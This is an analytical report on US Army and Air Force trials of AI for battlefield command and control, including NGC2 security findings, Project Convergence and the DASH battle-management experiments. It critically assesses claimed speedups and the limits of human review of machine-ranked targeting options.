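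Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed review. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". In a system that recommends targets, an intruder who could alter the reported position of a friendly unit might cause the software to nominate that unit as a target.

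Anduril responded that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir's spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities "were found in the Palantir platform", a statement that did not cover the rest of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and mitigating risks. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the leakers of bad faith. He told reporters that the company had since turned on security features that were already in Lattice but missing from the first prototype, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

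In these replies, nobody disputes that the prototype had the flaws when Chiulli wrote, and Luckey's explanation more or less confirms it. Whether the Army has fixed them is harder to judge from outside. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment, and that Army Cyber Command has tested the system's defenses. Monitoring tools also quarantined one application that was behaving strangely. These are the right kinds of measures, but the evidence for them comes from the officials in charge, who are also under pressure to move quickly. Chiulli had complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system", and within weeks Joseph Welch, the Army's lead for NGC2, told reporters that the Army could approve new software in days instead of nearly a year.

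### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The largest test of NGC2 took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Welch said at TechNet Augusta that nearly 9,000 soldiers from six brigades took part and carried out more than 2,000 fire missions, SIGNAL Media reported. Ellis, however, lists only "pieces" of the aviation and sustainment brigades. Military Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026) gives a total of some 10,000 participants, including allies and companies. The tanks and snipers in the mock battle fired blanks, according to Axios, so the 2,000 missions are probably better evidence of how many orders the system could process than of how many targets it could destroy.

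Welch said that connectivity "remained strong" despite constant interference, and that the main weakness was power supply in the heat. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), whose reporter spent four days at the exercise and spoke with dozens of soldiers, is less favorable. Soldiers described connection problems as semi-frequent and said that some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Hardware overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios found others keeping whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. DefenseScoop's account deserves more weight on this point because it draws on interviews with users, while Signal was reporting a speech by the official responsible for the program.

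The soldiers did find parts of NGC2 useful, especially the live tracking of friendly positions and some applications that used AI. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) quotes Ellis telling reporters that "what really worked was the common visualization", a shared view of where both sides were. That view depends mostly on radios and shared data.

Ellis also told Signal that NGC2 had increased the volume of fires by 60% and that the division took less than four minutes to process each target. He attributed much of the increase to better targeting and use of data. The 60% figure came from the experience of someone Signal described as a command post leader, but Ellis spoke of fires "coming at him", which suggests that the leader may have been commanding the opposing force. Signal doesn't report what the 60% was measured against. Four minutes is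 more than seven times FIRESTORM's 32 seconds, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing, and a division fighting for days is a far more realistic test than a demonstration.

None of these results isolates the effect of AI, and neither do the 25th Division's. The division reported faster artillery missions after adding an AI system and data platform, new targeting software, better electronic warfare tools and 5G links between one exercise and the next, according to Soldier Systems Daily. Any of the four could have caused the improvement.

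The best clue comes from the first Ivy Sting exercise, in September 2025. Anduril reported that crews using the Artillery Execution Suite fired "digitally in seconds" while crews with the older system struggled with delays. Anduril was praising its own project, but the crews did work side by side. The division had not yet introduced AI target recognition, so much of the speed gain may have come from replacing voice calls and retyping with digital messages. To measure what AI adds, the Army could give two similar staffs the same sensor data, turn on the recognition model for only one, and compare their speed and mistakes.

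In a similar effort outside NGC2, the 41st Field Artillery Brigade compared targeting plans written by people with plans written by CamoGPT, an Army large language model. According to an account published by DVIDS, the military's media service, the comparison showed "both the promise and limitations" of the method. Drafting a plan is a different task from recognizing a tank, so the comparison can't replace a test of NGC2.

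### Maven and the wider rollout

The Army tested the Maven Smart System at Yuma in 2020, on a drone that also carried a rival recognition system for comparison. The XVIII Airborne Corps began its own experiments with Maven that August, and the first did not go especially well. By 2022, however, 20 people at the corps could use Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). This is the Army's most striking claim for AI, but even if the count is right, other technologies that improved over those 19 years may account for part of the difference.

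Army officials are now placing Maven at the Command and General Staff College so captains and majors can learn it before their units receive it. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) introduces Maven as a tool for modernizing "training and education", which understates its role, since US forces had used it to choose targets in Iran.

In the same article, Paul Reese, an Army modernization official, said in August 2026 that everyone would get a piece of either NGC2 or C2NOW, a related hardware upgrade, within about 30 months. SIGNAL Media has noted that Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey presented a 30-month plan to implement NGC2 across the Army at the same conference a year earlier. The target date had therefore moved from early 2028 to early 2029, and a unit could now meet it with C2NOW alone.

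Auditors expect NGC2 to take longer. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule or cost information for the program. That puts at risk even the Army's tentative goal, reported by MeriTalk, of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. In late 2025, Congress considered withholding half of the program's development money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

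The rollout has begun all the same. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps, in Texas, is receiving the transport and infrastructure layers but not yet the data and application layers. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, is due to get all four, and the Army was delivering the software in October. That month the Army also announced $93.6 million in contracts for nine companies to write applications, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. Anduril's contract for the common data layer could be worth up to $1.8 billion.

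I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout its units by the end of fiscal 2027. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, told reporters this would depend on resources he doesn't control. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, put the Army's 2027 request at $904 million for developing and scaling NGC2, while Axios reported $4 billion for testing and building it. The two figures probably cover different parts of the program. As of late October, Congress had not settled the funding.

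## Air Force trials of AI for battle management

The Air Force's early demonstrations of ABMS, its contribution to JADC2, mainly tested connections between forces. In December 2019, converted F-16 fighters simulated cruise missiles approaching the United States. A new network relayed the warning to a Navy destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, Air Force and Navy fighters, an Army rocket unit and special forces on the ground. In the Air Force's own release, *Military conducts first test of Advanced Battle Management System*, Bousie and Pope presented AI as something ABMS would support later. Will Roper, the service's acquisition chief, credited cloud computing, networking and software.

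The second demonstration ended on September 3, 2020, and was much larger, with 70 industry teams and 30 locations. A hypervelocity projectile shot down a drone that stood in for a cruise missile. Gen. Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said the demonstration had ended his skepticism about AI. But Roper told reporters that the AI tools for generating courses of action had "more work to do", and that connections between the test ranges had dropped out all day. Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* covered both men's views, despite its favorable headline. The official release, Pope's *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together*, quotes VanHerck on AI but leaves out Roper's reservation.

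A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, then reviewed the program in *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022). By then, the Air Force had held five demonstrations and canceled a sixth for lack of money, and Congress had cut the program's 2021 budget request roughly in half. The committee considered the program's budget requests reasonable, but worried that ABMS would struggle to meet operational needs without clearer and more detailed planning. It also supported the demand by Frank Kendall, the new Air Force secretary, for measurements of whether ABMS improved on existing command and control. The first planned purchase was sensible but had little to do with AI. It was a set of radio pods for tanker aircraft that would let F-22 and F-35 fighters exchange data despite their incompatible radios.

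The committee also warned against treating ABMS as another name for JADC2. To describe the Army's and Navy's separate efforts, it cited Underwood and Ackerman's April 2021 Signal article, in which Crall worried about the services drifting apart. So specialists used the magazine as a source, at least for what each service was doing.

### A chart of 52 decisions

The Air Force needed a list of the decisions commanders and their staffs make before it could measure an improvement in command and control. In 2022 its ABMS Cross-Functional Team, which works out what the service needs from the program, began the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes 52 subfunctions, each a specific decision, along with the information needed to make it. Thirteen belong to battle management,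 which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight.

The Air Force has focused on three of the 13, and each supplies the input for the next. Suppose a radar picks up an unknown ship.

- "Perceive actionable entity" means working out what could be done about the ship, such as striking it, jamming its radar or watching it, and which of these actions the rules of engagement permit.
- "Match effectors" is the Air Force's name for weapon-target pairing, though the "effector" may also be a jammer or a cyber tool.
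- "Generate battle courses of action" adds everything else the chosen weapon needs, such as a tanker, an escort, a data link and a schedule.

The Transformational Model is a detailed chart, and companies write separate programs to perform the functions on it, though Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* called the model itself an AI. According to Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, the chart is meant to separate the tasks that suit machines from those that require people. Col. Jonathan Zall, who developed the chart, wants people to keep making the decisions that call for moral judgment.

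That division is less clear than it looks in the chart, because choosing a weapon involves more than computation. Battle managers also weigh the risk to civilians, so a program that ranks weapons must have some setting for how much risk is acceptable. Whoever chooses that setting has made part of the moral decision in advance. Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, told Signal that the model should help senior leaders decide where to limit the machines for ethical reasons, and added that "we are not there fully".

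### DASH 1 and DASH 2

Ohlund's remark comes from SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, a 2026 article based on interviews with him and Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the Air Force's battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The article describes the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in an unclassified building in Las Vegas. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force watched battle managers at work and wrote small programs called microservices to help with one function on the chart. The Air Force then compared the results with those of people working unaided, a clearer baseline than any of the Army's trials had.

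DASH 1, in April 2025, covered the first of the three functions. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell seven-fold, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), a release from the Air Force unit's public affairs office. The release also reported that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with error rates similar to people's. Since the crews always used the software second, practice probably explains some of the gain, though it's unlikely to explain a factor of seven.

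DASH 2 dealt with "match effectors", the task of finding the right combination of weapons and supporting systems. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that he usually needs one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, and that finding them all is slow. The scenario also included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools that some of the Air Force participants barely knew.

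Signal reported that the software answered in less than 10 seconds, produced 30 times more options than people alone and made errors about as often as people did. Signal got these figures from Henley, so they are the Air Force's own results, reported secondhand. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, said that software took about eight seconds to produce 10 options while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That would make the software 120 times faster per batch, or 400 times faster per option, as Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

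The officers may have been timing different things. A crew that gets its suggestions in eight seconds and takes a minute to choose one would be about 14 times as fast as a crew that needs 16 minutes, which is close to Ohlund's number.

Signal also misdates two of the experiments, placing DASH 2 in September 2025 and DASH 3 in December. Photographs of DASH 2 in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) are dated July 29, and a DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event that month. DASH 3 was under way in September, when Claude told reporters he had attended its opening the week before. Signal may have taken the September date from the release announcing DASH 2's results, which appeared that month. The December date is harder to explain. Neither mistake affects the findings.

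### Six thousand solutions and one officer

Two of the companies at DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem and almost 17 hours to review the whole set, so nobody could have reviewed them all during the exercise.

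The software ranked its suggestions according to the commander's intent, often giving reasons, and in practice officers would look at the first few. Its usefulness therefore depends much more on the quality of the top three or four suggestions than on the total number, and the Air Force has published no error rate for those. The overall rate can be misleading. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, which at 300 per problem would mean 90 invalid ones. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm "would have" raised the figure above 90%, but the crews apparently did not test the fixed version.

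Software that generates bad options may also rank them highly, where they can do more harm than at the bottom of a list. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave The War Zone the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from it. If the software doesn't account for the weather when it generates options, it probably won't when it ranks them either, and it could put the useless weapon first. An officer in a hurry could easily miss the error, because the rest of the plan might be right.

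Ohlund explained the distinction in Signal's headline between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop helps create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and makes all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. By this definition, an officer who picks from a ranked list of 300 is on the loop. Finney's assurance that a human will always be the final decision-maker is true of both arrangements, so readers can learn little from it about how much the human contributes.

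In debates about autonomous weapons, "on the loop" often refers to a machine that acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it, which is much more independence than Ohlund described. Claude, from Ohlund's own team, said a human would have to be "in the loop" to make sure the machine's plans were all viable and to make the decision. A person can do that for ten plans, losing some of the time saved, but not for 6,000 in an hour. Signal's article doesn't include Claude's warning, which he had given at a public conference months earlier.

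At Project Convergence in 2020, operators approved the target and the weapon separately, and the system recommended only one weapon. An officer at DASH 2 had more options, but only those the software had selected. The Air Force could measure how well people review these selections by planting faulty plans near the top of the list and counting how many they approve.

### DASH 3

Signal's article describes DASH 3, the test of courses of action, but doesn't give the results, which Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reported in January. The software generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

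The result is striking, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley gave no figures for the other tools or for the best human crew. Trained military personnel also failed surprisingly often, more than half the time. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund says this was because the tasks were somewhat outside their usual jobs. The problems included protecting a disabled Navy vessel and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

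People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapon data before the experiment. The people forgot some of it under pressure, and Ohlund pointed out that "the computer does not forget". But the company with the 97% score had first put the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. This was legitimate, and a real headquarters might do the same. Still, some of the credit belongs to the people who cleaned the data, and the score may fall when new information arrives disorganized during a battle.

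Signal's account of DASH 3 is most likely to mislead readers about weather, the subject of Claude's example from DASH 2. The article calls weather data "a key focus" of the event. But according to Henley, the simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, and Ohlund said that weather "wasn't a primary focus". Finney's comments to Signal are compatible with this, since he described weather as something for the crew to discuss and work through. A reader of the article could still easily conclude that the Air Force had tested a fix for the DASH 2 problem, but the 97% score is not evidence of such a fix.

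Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, or false or irrelevant AI output. That is encouraging, especially for tools based on large language models, which may not know military jargon. Still, even the best tool failed 3% of the time. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was skeptical at first, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start. Her assessment is more modest than the headline figures and probably a more useful guide to how officers would work with such tools.

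### Unclassified, short and run by the service

The Air Force had good reasons to keep DASH unclassified. Certifying new software for classified networks can take months, and an unclassified event let six companies and two allies take part in Las Vegas. Such an event can show that programmers can build a usable tool for one narrow decision in two weeks, and it can expose bad ideas at little expense. At DASH 2, Mohan saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognize a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organize its data better.

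The drawback is that everyone worked with approximations of the real weapon data. This may have hurt the officers more than the software, because experienced officers know the real figures and had to set them aside. Software that does well with approximations may also do worse when a missile's true range depends on altitude, temperature and an enemy's secret countermeasures. Two weeks is too short to learn whether officers stop checking a tool that has been right for months. A simulated enemy also doesn't study the software and look for ways to fool it.

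The Air Force also designed the scenarios, ran the trials and announced the results. Researchers from the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload, which is better than relying on impressions, but the wing belongs to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a partner in the experiments. The releases omit the number of plans that people produced, the spread of the scores, the judges' method and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between 97% and 48% would recur in a second trial.

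Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three of those steps at an event called MASH, in which the M stands for "multi-decision". One company's software proposed actions, a second company's matched weapons to them, and a third company's built the full plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between the programs, so that the Air Force could replace one without rebuilding the rest. Members of the Space Force operated the tools for the first time.

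Testing the steps together is more realistic, partly because errors can accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three will be right about 91% of the time. An officer who checks the output between steps could catch some errors but would slow the process.

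Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This five- or sixfold speedup is far smaller than the 400-fold speedup calculated from DASH 2, but it is more informative because it counts tasks that a crew finished. However, it is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the data analysis was continuing and only initial trends were available.

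A later sprint, with a crew led by a Space Force member, produced even less public evidence. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which DVIDS dates to September 8, mentions quantitative data but gives no times or error rates. The Air Force evidently has such numbers, because the software now shows companies and operators in real time how each run compares with the baseline.

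The Air Force plans to move tools that pass these trials to classified networks, where it could repeat the comparison with real weapon data and crews who know that data. Ohlund also wants future scenarios to be more ambiguous, with trade-offs and no perfect answer. These would be closer to war but much harder to score, because judges can agree more easily on whether a missile can reach a ship than on whether it would have been wiser to wait.
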